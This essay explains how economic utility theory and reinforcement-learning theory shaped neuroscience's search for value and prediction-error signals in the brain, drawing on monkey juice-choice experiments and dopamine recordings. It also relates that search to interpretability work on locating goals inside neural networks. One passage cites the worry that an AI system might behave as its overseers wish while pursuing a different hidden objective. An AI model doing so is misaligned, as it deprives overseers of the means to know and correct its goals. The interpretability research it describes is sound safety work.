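# How economic and learning theory guided the search for value signals in the brain, and what that implies for finding goals in neural networks

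## The search for value in the brain and the question it raises

Neuroeconomics uses the theories and methods of economics, psychology and neuroscience to study how people and animals make decisions. In one standard experiment, a monkey chooses between two kinds of juice. On each trial it sees an offer of some amount of juice A and some amount of juice B, picks one by moving its eyes, and drinks it. It prefers A when the amounts are equal, but takes B if there is enough more of it. Its choices therefore show a tradeoff between kind and amount, and some activity in its brain may represent what each offer is worth to it.

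Since the 1990s neuroscientists have looked for value signals in the brain, and they took much of their idea of what to look for from two mathematical theories. Expected-utility theory is economists' account of consistent choice, and reinforcement-learning theory describes how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error. Kable (2025), in *Neuroeconomics*, dates the start of neuroeconomics to around 2000, when neuroscientists who had begun to study how brains make decisions borrowed formal models from economics and the psychology of choice, while some behavioural economists turned to neuroscience for evidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Society for Neuroeconomics*, researchers incorporated a formal society in New York in 2005. About 80 people attended its first official meeting, at Kiawah Island in South Carolina, and about 130 attended the next year.

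### What an option is worth to a chooser

Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular chooser, as inferred from that chooser's choices. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out that the economic term refers to what an individual chooses, not to the pleasure the individual consciously feels. Economists call a preference inferred from choices rather than reports a revealed preference. The idea suits work with monkeys, which cannot tell experimenters what they prefer.

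The juice task turns choices into a number. In the version that Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) used in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, a session ran to about 400 trials, and the amounts on offer changed from trial to trial. The experimenters then fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices. Leaving out a term for the order in which the two offers appeared, the curve is

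P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A)),

where q_A and q_B are the amounts offered and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its argument is zero. The monkey is at its indifference point, where it picks each juice equally often, when q_B / q_A = exp(−a₀/a₁). That ratio is the relative value of the two juices. The steepness a₁ measures how consistent the animal is. A steep curve means that it almost always switches at the same ratio, and a shallow one means that its choices scatter.

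If the ratio is 3, one drop of A is worth three drops of B to this monkey in this session, and two drops of A are worth six of B, provided value grows in proportion to amount.

Physically similar rewards often differ in value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* gives the example of a third steak at dinner, which is hardly attractive although it is much like the first two. Satiety, delay and risk all change a reward's value. To capture the effect of risk, economists use a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a chooser's decisions can be described as picking the option with the highest expected number. Such a function exists only if the choices meet certain consistency conditions, called the utility axioms. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) estimated a utility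 function for each of two monkeys from their choices between gambles and sure amounts of juice. The monkeys were risk seeking when the amounts were small, valuing a gamble above a sure reward equal to its average, and risk averse when the amounts were larger. Their utility curves therefore bent upwards at first and flattened out later, so the same extra drop of juice added more utility at some points than at others.

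The value of a given amount of reward can vary even for the same animal. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) taught monkeys over several years to bid for juice under rules that penalize inaccurate bids. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and the responses of their dopamine neurons varied with the bids. Experimenters can measure an amount of juice directly, but they have to infer its value from the animal's behavior, so any claim to have found a value signal is only as reliable as that estimate.

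Learning theory supplies a different quantity, the reward prediction error, which in its simplest form is the reward received minus the reward expected. If a monkey gets three drops of juice, the error is +1 if it expected two, 0 if it expected three, and −1 if it expected four. The three drops may be worth the same to the monkey in every case, even though the error differs. The fuller definition comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that updates each estimate of value from the next one. It adds any change in expected future reward, so a light that unexpectedly signals juice produces an error before the juice arrives.

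Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, reviews evidence that dopamine neurons fire a short burst when reward is better than predicted, fall briefly below their usual rate when it is worse, and do not respond when it is as predicted. He argues that the signal is an error in subjective value, not in a physical amount such as millilitres of juice. If he is right, the same neurons carry both the prediction error from learning theory and the subjective value from economics.

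### Recording a neuron and correlating it with a variable

To record from a single neuron, a physiologist lowers a fine electrode into the brain until its tip lies close to one cell and picks up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that the cell produces. The physiologist counts the spikes in a chosen window of time, say the half-second after an offer appears, and divides by the length of the window to get a firing rate. Over a few hundred trials this gives a long list of pairs: a firing rate, and the value of the offer on that trial. The next step is to fit a line,

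firing rate = b₀ + b₁ × value,

and to ask whether b₁ differs reliably from zero and whether value accounts for the firing better than other candidates do. When both hold, neuroscientists say that the neuron encodes value. The word is a piece of shorthand for a statistical relation.

The other candidates include the number of drops, the kind of juice, the side of the screen on which an option appears and the eye movement the monkey is about to make. A good design separates these from value. With a relative value of 3, one drop of A and three drops of B are worth the same, though they differ in volume and taste. A cell that fires equally for both, and fires more as either amount grows, tracks something closer to value than to volume. Swapping the two offers between left and right separates value from side and movement.

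*Offer value cells* are neurons whose firing follows the value of one of the goods on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that their firing rate rises linearly with that value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range of values available in the session. If the largest offer of a juice doubles, each extra drop adds about half as many spikes as before. So although the relation is linear, a researcher cannot convert a firing rate into drops without knowing the range of offers in that session.

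A harder problem is that the analysis can only compare variables that researchers thought to test. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) gave monkeys options with several attributes, showed each attribute as a separate cue, and tracked where the animals looked. Neurons that might have seemed to signal an option's total value instead followed the value of whichever attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. An experiment that neither separated the attributes nor tracked gaze would have trouble distinguishing these two signals. Even a strong correlation also cannot establish that the rest of the brain uses the signal.

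### The regions and their connections

Four brain regions come up often in this research. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, where the activity of many neurons varies with the value of offers. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies beside it, low in the brain and towards the midline. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that receives most dopamine signals and helps select and learn actions. The midbrain dopamine neurons sit in two neighbouring clusters near the top of the brainstem, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and release the chemical dopamine where they project.

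*The Reward Circuit* (Haber and Knutson, 2009) describes how these regions form a loop. The ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, gets its main cortical input from the OFC and the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner face of the frontal lobe. It also gets a massive input from the dopamine neurons, and sends output to the neighbouring ventral pallidum and back to the midbrain. From there the path returns to the prefrontal cortex through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. The first hint of such a circuit came in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for electrical stimulation at particular sites in their brains.

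The signals that travel around the loop are less well understood than its wiring. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* sets out the usual hypothesis, that dopamine neurons strengthen or weaken the links in the striatum between a stimulus and a response, depending on whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted. This leaves open where dopamine neurons get the information needed for a prediction error. One proposal is that it comes from the OFC, partly directly and partly through the ventral striatum and a small nucleus called the habenula. Because these regions have so many connections, a signal in one is likely to leave traces in others, and researchers have reported subjective-value signals well outside the OFC. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists such signals in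 the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the dorsal striatum and part of the thalamus.

Another difficulty is that anatomists do not label the frontal lobe identically in monkeys and people, as Haber and Knutson warn. Area 11, for example, belongs to the OFC in monkeys and does not reach the midline, but in humans it does reach the midline. Scanners cannot resolve these divisions, so imaging researchers use broader regions. This matters because the evidence from the two species comes from different methods and somewhat different places. The monkey evidence comes mostly from single cells in the OFC. Human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen, and find correlates of subjective value most consistently in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum.

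### What it can mean to find a goal

A neuroscientist who reports finding a goal in a brain could mean several things, each of which requires different evidence.

One kind of finding is locating where the brain represents value. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School reported neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) whose activity followed the values of different juices on a single scale. The Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) compared the problem to weighing apples against oranges, which have no natural common measure. The common currency hypothesis holds that the brain puts unlike goods on one scale to compare them. Recording neurons and correlating their activity with value are the right methods for this kind of finding.

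In the juice experiments, the experimenters learned what a monkey valued from its choices, which they could have done without electrodes. Its choices showed, for example, that it liked juice A three times as much as juice B. A curve fitted to those choices supplied the scale of value, and the experimenters then tested the neurons against it. The recordings showed where in the brain an already known preference was represented. The experimenters also decided which goods to offer, so they never had to work out from the neurons that the animal cared about juice.

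To find out whether a value signal drives behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it and watch what the animal does. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the medial OFC of rats as the animals chose between goods, and the choices did not change. They had earlier obtained the same result with the lateral OFC. The inactivation did work, since it disrupted the same rats' performance on a task in which each successive reward takes more effort to earn. Yet when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, inactivated the lateral orbital area of mice, choices became erratic and the relative values of the juices shifted. A region can carry a value signal that a given choice does not depend on. An animal can also act from habit, repeating a response it learned through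 reward whether or not it still wants the result.

People who study artificial neural networks also have reasons to look for goals inside them. A network learns from data and reward, and nobody writes its goals into it, so its developers may not know what it has come to pursue. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda for detecting the objectives of AI systems, starts from the worry that behaviour is not enough to identify them, because a system might act as its overseers wish while aiming at something else. It defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to a target outcome. In a chess program, this is the function that scores positions.

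The agenda includes a small test on networks that steer a mouse through a maze. The test used probes, small models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. The researchers predicted that the middle and later layers of a network trained to reach cheese would encode the cheese's location but little about a red gem, which was irrelevant to reaching the cheese. Both predictions held. In those layers, probes located the cheese better in the cheese-trained network than in an untrained network or one trained to go to the top right corner. They located the gem about as poorly in the cheese-trained network as in the untrained one.

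The result is suggestive, but it concerns where the network represents the location of the cheese, which is relevant to its goal but is a fact about the maze. The researchers concede that their criteria cannot yet distinguish an objective from other information the network uses to choose, and that they have no way to find the mechanism that selects actions. There might also be no stored value to find. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* raises the possibility that some networks go straight from a representation of the situation to an action, without representing outcomes.

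These difficulties make the brain research interesting to people who work on AI. According to the theory-first claim, nobody can reliably locate the goals of a learning system without first having a formal theory of what goals are. A formal theory here is a mathematical account of choice or learning that defines a quantity and specifies how that quantity must behave. The brain research appears to support this claim because, as the story is usually told, neuroscientists had the equations for value and prediction error before they found the signals.

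## What the theories of utility and of learning predict

The equations in that story come from two traditions. The older one begins in 1738, when the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people judge a gamble by the utility of its possible outcomes rather than the money alone. He imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. He explained that an extra ducat adds less utility the more ducats a person already has. If the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to existing wealth, then utility grows as the logarithm of wealth.

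In modern notation, the expected utility of a gamble is

U = Σ p(x) u(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x, u(x) is its utility, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Suppose that the poor man owns 1,000 ducats. With a logarithmic u, the ticket is worth as much to him as a certain gain of about 3,600 ducats, so an offer of 9,000 is excellent. A man with 100,000 ducats who buys the ticket ends up with either 91,000 or 111,000. That gamble has the same expected utility as owning about 100,500 for certain, so the purchase leaves him slightly better off.

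Bernoulli's idea was partly a claim about the mind. According to *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020), he, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham all held that people choose by computing and comparing subjective values. Economists later kept the mathematics but dropped this claim.

### From felt utility to consistent choice

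Caplin and Dean's *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* traces how economists' view of utility changed. Early economists could not explain why diamonds cost so much more than water, which people need to live. In the late nineteenth century, their successors answered that prices reflect the utility of one more unit, and that one more glass of water is worth little where water is plentiful. Some then wanted to measure utility directly with a kind of "hedonometer". The economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that the only legitimate comparisons are better, worse and indifferent.

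Pareto's point distinguishes ordinal from cardinal value. An ordinal scale only ranks options, while a cardinal scale also indicates how much better one option is than another. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 100, 5 and 4. Her choices among the three drinks don't favour either set of numbers.

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson asked how maximizing utility, which nobody can observe, would restrict a person's choices. In the simplest case, the choices must satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses x over y in one situation must not choose y over x in another. Caplin and Dean stress that Samuelson would have declared the concept of utility maximization vacuous if it had placed no restriction on choices. Because it does restrict them, experimenters can test for violations,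 and they have found them. For instance, rewording a question can reverse a preference.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended the approach to gambles in 1944. They listed the conditions that a person's choices must satisfy for the person to appear to maximize U. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in probability could make up for them.

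The most contested condition is independence. If a chooser prefers gamble p to gamble q, then mixing each with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not change the preference. This follows from the formula for U, since the third gamble adds the same amount to both sides. A chooser behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some u if and only if they satisfy all the conditions.

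People do violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Under the formula, preferring the certain million requires that

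0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0),

while preferring the 10% chance of five million requires exactly the reverse. No utility function allows both.

Neuroscientists had a reason to use the theory despite such failures. The philosopher Hartner (2014) explains in *From desire to subjective value* that they can look for neural mechanisms that fit the theory where it predicts choices well, then study how those mechanisms behave when people break the axioms.

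### How far choices fix the scale

Suppose that a monkey's utilities for no juice, one drop and two drops are 0, 6 and 10. One certain drop, at 6, beats an even chance of two drops or none, at 5. Now replace u with 3u + 2, so that the utilities become 2, 20 and 32. The certain drop scores 20 and the gamble 17, and the monkey makes the same choice. The same holds for every other gamble, because probabilities add up to 1 and therefore

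Σ p(x) [3u(x) + 2] = 3 Σ p(x) u(x) + 2.

Tripling every option's score and adding 2 does not change which option scores highest, and the same is true of any other positive multiplier with any other constant.

Squaring the utilities does change the choices. The squared values, 0, 36 and 100, still rank the amounts correctly, but the gamble now scores higher than the certain drop, 50 to 36. So choices between certain rewards reveal only the order of the utilities, whereas choices between gambles also reveal the relative size of the steps between them. The step from nothing to one drop is 1.5 times the step from one drop to two, both on the original scale and after the change to 3u + 2. The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

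Because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, a cell that fires 5 + 2u spikes per second and a cell that fires 40 + 0.5u match the monkey's choices equally well. So does a cell that fires 60 − 2u and slows down as value rises. An experimenter can test only whether firing is a linear function of u. The constants b₀ and b₁ in the usual regression absorb the arbitrary zero and unit.

Choices constrain the values even less when an experiment offers only guaranteed amounts of juice. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three drops of B, a value of 3 for each offer fits its choices, but so does a value of 9 for each if all the other values are squared too. A report that a neuron's firing rises linearly with value therefore depends on a further assumption, usually that value is proportional to the amount of juice.

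Firing rates don't have this ambiguity, because a rate of zero means that the neuron isn't spiking. Wu and Glimcher (2018) conclude in *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* that no measurement in the nervous system can be a measurement of utility itself. They reserve the term "subjective value" for the neural quantity, which ranges from 0 to about 1,000, the firing rates a neuron can physically produce. Researchers then look for neurons whose subjective value is linearly related to the expected utility they estimated from choices.

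### The prediction error, worked through one trial

Reinforcement-learning theory starts from a different problem, how an agent can learn what to expect when a reward comes only after a delay. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the temporal-difference method to solve it. The value V of a moment is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect from then on, discounted for delay. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1.

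If the agent's estimates are right, the value of the present moment equals, on average, the reward that arrives now plus the discounted value of the next moment. The prediction error measures how far this fails:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

The agent then moves its estimate V(now) by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate. It can learn before the final outcome, because a change in the next moment's estimate is enough to produce an error.

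In an example trial, a light comes on, and after a short delay a monkey gets juice worth 1. With γ = 1, the delay does not reduce the juice's value. Because the light comes at unpredictable times, the periods before the light and after the juice both keep a value of about 0. Before learning, the monkey expects nothing from the light or the delay, so the only prediction error occurs when the juice arrives, and it equals 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.

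After many trials the light and the delay both have a value of 1. When the light comes on, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because the monkey now expects juice. During the delay nothing changes, and the error is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

| Stage of learning | Error when the light comes on | Error when the delay starts | Error when juice is due |
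|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third trial (α = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Over the first three trials, the error moves back in time. On the first trial, the delay acquires a value of 0.5 because it came just before the juice. On the second, the light acquires some value because the delay that followed it already had value. By the third, there is a positive error at every step, with the largest in the middle. This version of the method therefore predicts that, while the animal is learning, a response should also appear between the light and the juice.

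Discounting also predicts that a light will evoke a weaker response if it announces juice far in the future than if it announces juice soon. With γ = 0.9, the delay is worth 1 and the light 0.9 after learning, and the error when the light comes on is 0.81. Each extra step of waiting would reduce that error by another 10%.

The theory takes the number r as given. In a computer program, the programmer sets it, but for an animal, researchers have to decide how much reward a drop of juice provides, and any test of the theory depends on that decision.

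### Three conditions that any prediction error must meet

To test whether a brain signal is a prediction error, researchers usually assume that reward is proportional to the amount of juice or money, pick a learning rule to represent what the subject expects, calculate an error for every trial, and look for activity that correlates with it. Caplin and Dean object that this tests the hypothesis and the assumptions together. A poor correlation may be due to the wrong learning rule, and a good correlation might also have come from a different signal. They simulated one published experiment and plotted the reward on each trial alongside the prediction errors from two different learning rules. The three lines nearly coincided, so a region that signaled only the reward would have looked like one that computed the error.

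Their alternative borrows Samuelson's method. In Caplin and Dean (2008), *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, they give the hypothesis axiomatic foundations. They consider a person who holds a lottery with known probabilities and then learns which prize it has paid. They ask what the response to that news must look like if some way of assigning reward to prizes and lotteries exists for which the response is a prediction error. The response has to grow with the reward of the prize, shrink with the reward that the lottery promised, and take a single constant level whenever the two are equal. Three conditions follow:

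- *Coherent prize dominance.* If one prize evokes a stronger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it must do so for every lottery that can yield both.
- *Coherent lottery dominance.* If a prize evokes a stronger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same must hold for any other prize that both lotteries can yield.
- *No surprise equivalence.* Every prize that the person was certain to get must evoke the same response, however good or bad it is.

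These conditions assume nothing about how much reward a prize contains. They hold whether utility rises steadily with money or levels off, and whether the person seeks or avoids risk. They require only that rewards and expectations stay the same throughout the experiment.

The table illustrates the test with invented numbers. Suppose that a lottery pays either a prize worth 1 or nothing, and that a brain area might carry one of three signals: the prediction error in its simplest form, a surprise signal equal to one minus the probability of whatever happened, or a pure reward signal equal to the reward. The percentages in the table are the chance of winning.

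| Signal | Wins at 25% | Wins at 75% | Gets nothing at 25% | Gets nothing at 75% | Certain prize | Certain nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prediction error meets all three conditions. The surprise signal fails coherent prize dominance, because winning evokes more activity than losing when the chance of winning is 25% but less when it is 75%. It also fails coherent lottery dominance. Reward alone fails the condition of no surprise equivalence, because the signal is 1 when a prize is certain and 0 when getting nothing is certain. The conditions therefore distinguish the prediction error hypothesis from two alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed for dopamine, which an ordinary correlation may fail to do.

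The three conditions also make the hypothesis refutable. If a signal breaks any of them, no choice of utilities, expectations or learning rate can turn it into a prediction error, which rules out every model of this kind at once. Researchers can also use the broken condition to decide what kind of model to try next. Meeting the conditions is less decisive. With two prizes, the three conditions guarantee that some assignment of rewards makes the signal a prediction error. With more prizes, the guarantee also requires two technical conditions on how smoothly the response varies. *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* reports that activity in the human striatum and several other areas met the conditions.

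A signal can pass without measuring the size of the errors. Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, show that their basic result supports only an ordinal version of the hypothesis. If one assignment of rewards fits the responses, so does any other that preserves the order. If one event evokes 20 spikes and another evokes 10, the first error was not necessarily twice as large. To compare the sizes of errors this way, researchers must also assume that the response depends on the simple difference between the reward obtained and the reward predicted. The temporal-difference equation includes that assumption and also treats the predicted reward as the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards. A brain could violate either assumption and still carry a prediction error in the ordinal sense.

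### Whether utility is anything in the head

The theorems of Samuelson and of von Neumann and Morgenstern show that consistent people choose *as if* they were maximizing a utility. Economists and neuroscientists disagree about how literally to take this. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) defended a non-literal reading with the example of an expert billiards player. We can predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he makes them as if he knew the complicated formulas for the best directions of travel, though nobody believes that he works through them. We trust the prediction because a player who could not somehow reach nearly the same result would not be an expert.

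On Friedman's view, a theory of choice should be judged by how well it predicts choices, and it need not describe the mechanism that produces them. A critic writing for Evonomics, an economics website, replies that the billiards analogy may be interesting but explains nothing about billiards players. That complaint is fair if the aim is to learn how the player makes his shots, but Friedman was not trying to explain that.

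The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, used the cautious reading to argue against neuroeconomics. As Caplin and Dean summarize the argument, economics and neuroscience use the same words for different things. To an economist, risk aversion is a pattern of preferences among gambles over wealth, while to a neuroscientist it is broader and involves fear and the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. On this view, economic models make no predictions about brain activity, so brain data can neither support nor refute them.

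Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec argue the opposite in *How can neuroscience inform economics* (2004). They grant that the "as if" approach made good sense, but only while the brain remained largely a black box. An Econlib commentator (2006) takes a position in between. He thinks neuroscience cannot contradict basic economics but may fill in details that economic theory leaves open, such as whether people value money directly or only for what it buys.

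Paul Glimcher, a founder of neuroeconomics, drops the "as if" altogether. In the model that he and Wu describe, a network of brain areas learns the subjective values of goods and actions and stores them as firing rates. A second network then compares the available options through competition between groups of neurons, and the most active group wins. The areas overlap and have many connections in both directions, so Wu and Glimcher do not regard the two stages as fully separate.

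If subjective value is a signal in the brain that causes choice, the theory makes predictions that the economist's version does not. Firing rates vary randomly from moment to moment, so a person should sometimes pick the less valuable of two options, most often when their values are close. Neural subjective value should also still predict choices when people break the axioms, because it causes those choices too. Glimcher (2022) offers an explanation for this inconsistency in *Efficiently irrational*. More precise neurons would make choices more consistent but use more energy, and the brain's level of precision may be an efficient compromise.

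One problem with the literal reading is deciding what the neural quantity is the value *of*. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) reviews a dispute over whether the brain assigns value to goods, such as a peach and a mango, or to actions, such as reaching for one of them. Choice data cannot settle the dispute, because a person who values peaches more and a person who values reaching for peaches more will both take the peach. Petracca also reports the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli's objection that neural utility has added new degrees of freedom to the concept of utility instead of making it more precise.

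Gul and Pesendorfer are right that a theorem about consistent choice implies nothing about neurons. A monkey's orderly choices don't show that its brain stores values. Ballesta and colleagues believe that it does, but they also write that behavioural measures are not sufficient to verify the idea. The utility theorem doesn't rule the idea out either, so it remains an empirical hypothesis that researchers can test with electrodes.

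Padoa-Schioppa (2008), in *The Syllogism of Neuro-Economics*, considered it an open question whether such findings would also improve economics. He expected any improvement to come through psychology, with neural data leading to better psychological theories and these to better economic models.

### Value in choice and value in learning

Both theories use the word "value", and many experiments on the two kinds of value involve recording from the same cells. Padoa-Schioppa, who studies economic choice, and Schoenbaum, who studies learning in rats, wrote *Dialogue on economic choice, learning theory, and neuronal representations* (2015) as a conversation because the two lines of research had remained largely distinct, although both often centred on the orbitofrontal cortex.

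In choice theory, value belongs to a good at the moment of decision, and the animal's choices are the evidence for it. In temporal-difference learning, value belongs to a situation and is a running estimate of all future reward, which the agent builds from past experience. This estimate is called a *cached* value because the agent stores it and looks it up. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Supports Behavior and Learning Using Inferred but not Cached Values* (Jones, Esber and colleagues, 2012) contrasts cached values with inferred values, which an agent works out when needed from its knowledge of cause and effect.

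A procedure called devaluation shows the difference. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it no longer wants them and gives it the lever again. If the rat works out what a press will bring, the value of pressing falls at once. If it relies on a cached value, that value stays the same until the rat presses, gets a pellet and finds it disappointing.

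Padoa-Schioppa and Schoenbaum agreed that what learning theorists call an outcome may correspond to what neuroeconomists call a good. They also agreed that the value of either is subjective, drops after devaluation, and is computed on the fly, though many other differences between the frameworks remained unresolved. So they did not mean the cached V of the temporal-difference equation. A cell firing in proportion to V could keep firing strongly for a lever whose pellets the rat no longer wants, and it would then count as a value signal in learning theory but not in choice theory.

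Utility and reward also differ in whether their zero point matters. Adding 2 to every utility doesn't change any choice between gambles, but adding 2 to the reward at every step can change what a learning agent does if its actions affect how long a task lasts. An agent that loses 1 point for each step it spends in a maze learns to leave quickly. If the designer adds 2 points to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best to stay inside. The zero point also matters for a signal meant to show whether things are going better or worse than expected.

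Some experiments concern only one of the two theories. Caplin and Dean point out that many tests of the dopamine hypothesis use Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal precedes a reward whatever the animal does. Because the animal makes no choice, an economist cannot infer a utility from the experiment.

If Schultz is right that dopamine neurons carry an error in subjective value, then the reward r in the error equation is itself a subjective value, which connects the theory of learning to the theory of utility. *The case for economics when dealing with biological reinforcement* argues for this on grounds of efficiency, because a learning signal in millilitres would need further translation before it could guide choice. Caplin and Dean treat the connection as a separate condition, under which whatever assignment of rewards explains the dopamine responses should also explain the animal's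 choices. The animal should then pick the lottery with the highest reward on that scale. Data could satisfy the three axioms and violate this condition if dopamine is only one of several influences on choice, which Caplin and Dean regard as the more standard scenario.

### What follows from theory alone

A device can satisfy choice theory without storing any values. Suppose it has three rules: take A over B, take B over C, and take A over C. Its choices are complete and transitive, as if it assigned the values 3, 2 and 1 to A, B and C, but an investigator searching its parts would find only the rules. Storing rules takes much more space than storing values as the number of goods grows, since ten goods need 45 such rules and only ten values. This is a reason to expect a brain that handles many goods to use a common scale, but it isn't proof, because a brain might save space in some other way.

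Learning theory leaves the same gap, because some of its methods improve a policy directly, without storing values.

The theories predict how the signals would have to behave if they existed. A neuron that carried the value of an offer would change its firing when the animal's preferences changed, even if the juice on offer stayed the same. A neuron that carried a prediction error would change its firing to match the errors in the worked trial, including a drop at the moment when the missing juice was due. The mathematics doesn't specify which part of the brain to record from, or whether any cell there will behave this way.

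## Recordings from orbitofrontal neurons during choice

Some of the first physiologists to look for the economists' variables in single cells looked outside the frontal lobe. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, a small part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. Physiologists thought that this area turned visual signals into commands for eye movements. In *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, Platt and Glimcher (1999) objected that models of such areas rarely included anything but sensory and motor signals. Nearly every mathematical theory of choice also needs the size and probability of the gain an action would bring. They therefore varied those two quantities and kept the visual stimuli and movements the same.

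In Platt and Glimcher's first experiment, a monkey stared at a central light while two more lights came on. The recorded cell fired strongly when the monkey looked at one of these and weakly when it looked at the other. The central light then turned red or green to show which of the two would earn juice. Across blocks of about 100 trials, Platt and Glimcher changed either the amount of juice for each movement or the probability that the monkey would have to make it. One cell fired faster when a movement earned 0.26 millilitres of juice than when it earned 0.09. Firing varied with the expected gain at some point in the trial in 62.5% of 40 cells, and with probability in 75% of the 20 cells tested for it. These effects were strongest early in the trial, before the monkey knew which movement would earn juice. Later, the cells' firing depended mostly on the movement itself.

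The monkey had no choice to make in those trials, so in a second experiment they removed the coloured cue and let the monkey look at either light. They estimated the value of each movement to the monkey from the difference between the rates at which the two movements had earned juice over the previous ten trials. This estimate came from the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's theory of how animals divide their behaviour between rewards, and it involves no utility function. The activity of 56% of the 36 cells followed this estimate at some point.

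A monkey probably attends more to a more valuable light, and prepares more readily to look at it. Either tendency could raise firing in an area involved in both attention and eye movements. Platt and Glimcher had good evidence against the attention explanation. In an earlier experiment, cells in this area had responded the same way to a distracting light whether or not it mattered to the task. In the choice task, the firing also followed value before the two lights came on, while the monkey stared at the central light in darkness.

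Their answer about movement planning was weaker. They argued that if plans compete according to the value of each action, the brain must estimate those values, so the planning account is essentially equivalent to theirs. That implies that the brain estimates value somewhere, but these cells might only reflect the effect of that estimate on the plan. In this task value always belonged to a movement towards a particular place, so raising the value also gave the monkey a reason to prepare the movement. Separating value from movement planning requires a task in which value belongs to a good, wherever the good appears.

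### From choices to candidate variables

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, used juices for this purpose and recorded from 931 cells in the OFC. The two offers appeared as groups of coloured squares on either side of the point the monkey was watching. The colour indicated the juice and the number of squares the amount. Either juice could appear on either side, and the monkey chose by looking left or right, so neither the place nor the movement was tied to a juice.

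They first worked out the indifference point and the relative value from the choices alone, using the curve described earlier. In one session the relative value was 4.1, so three drops of A were worth 12.3 drops of B to that monkey.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then divided each trial into seven time windows, because cells might respond at different moments. They used a three-way analysis of variance to test whether a cell's firing in each window depended on the offers, the side where each juice appeared, or the direction of the eye movement.

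They also listed variables that a cell might encode, including the value of one of the two offers, the value of the chosen juice, the value of the other juice, the sum of the two values and the difference between them. Other variables were counts of squares, regardless of value. They regressed the firing on each variable and compared how well the variables explained the responses of the whole population, because many of the variables are correlated. When the monkey takes juice A, for instance, the value of the offer of A and the value of the chosen juice are equal, so a cell that follows one will also correlate with the other.

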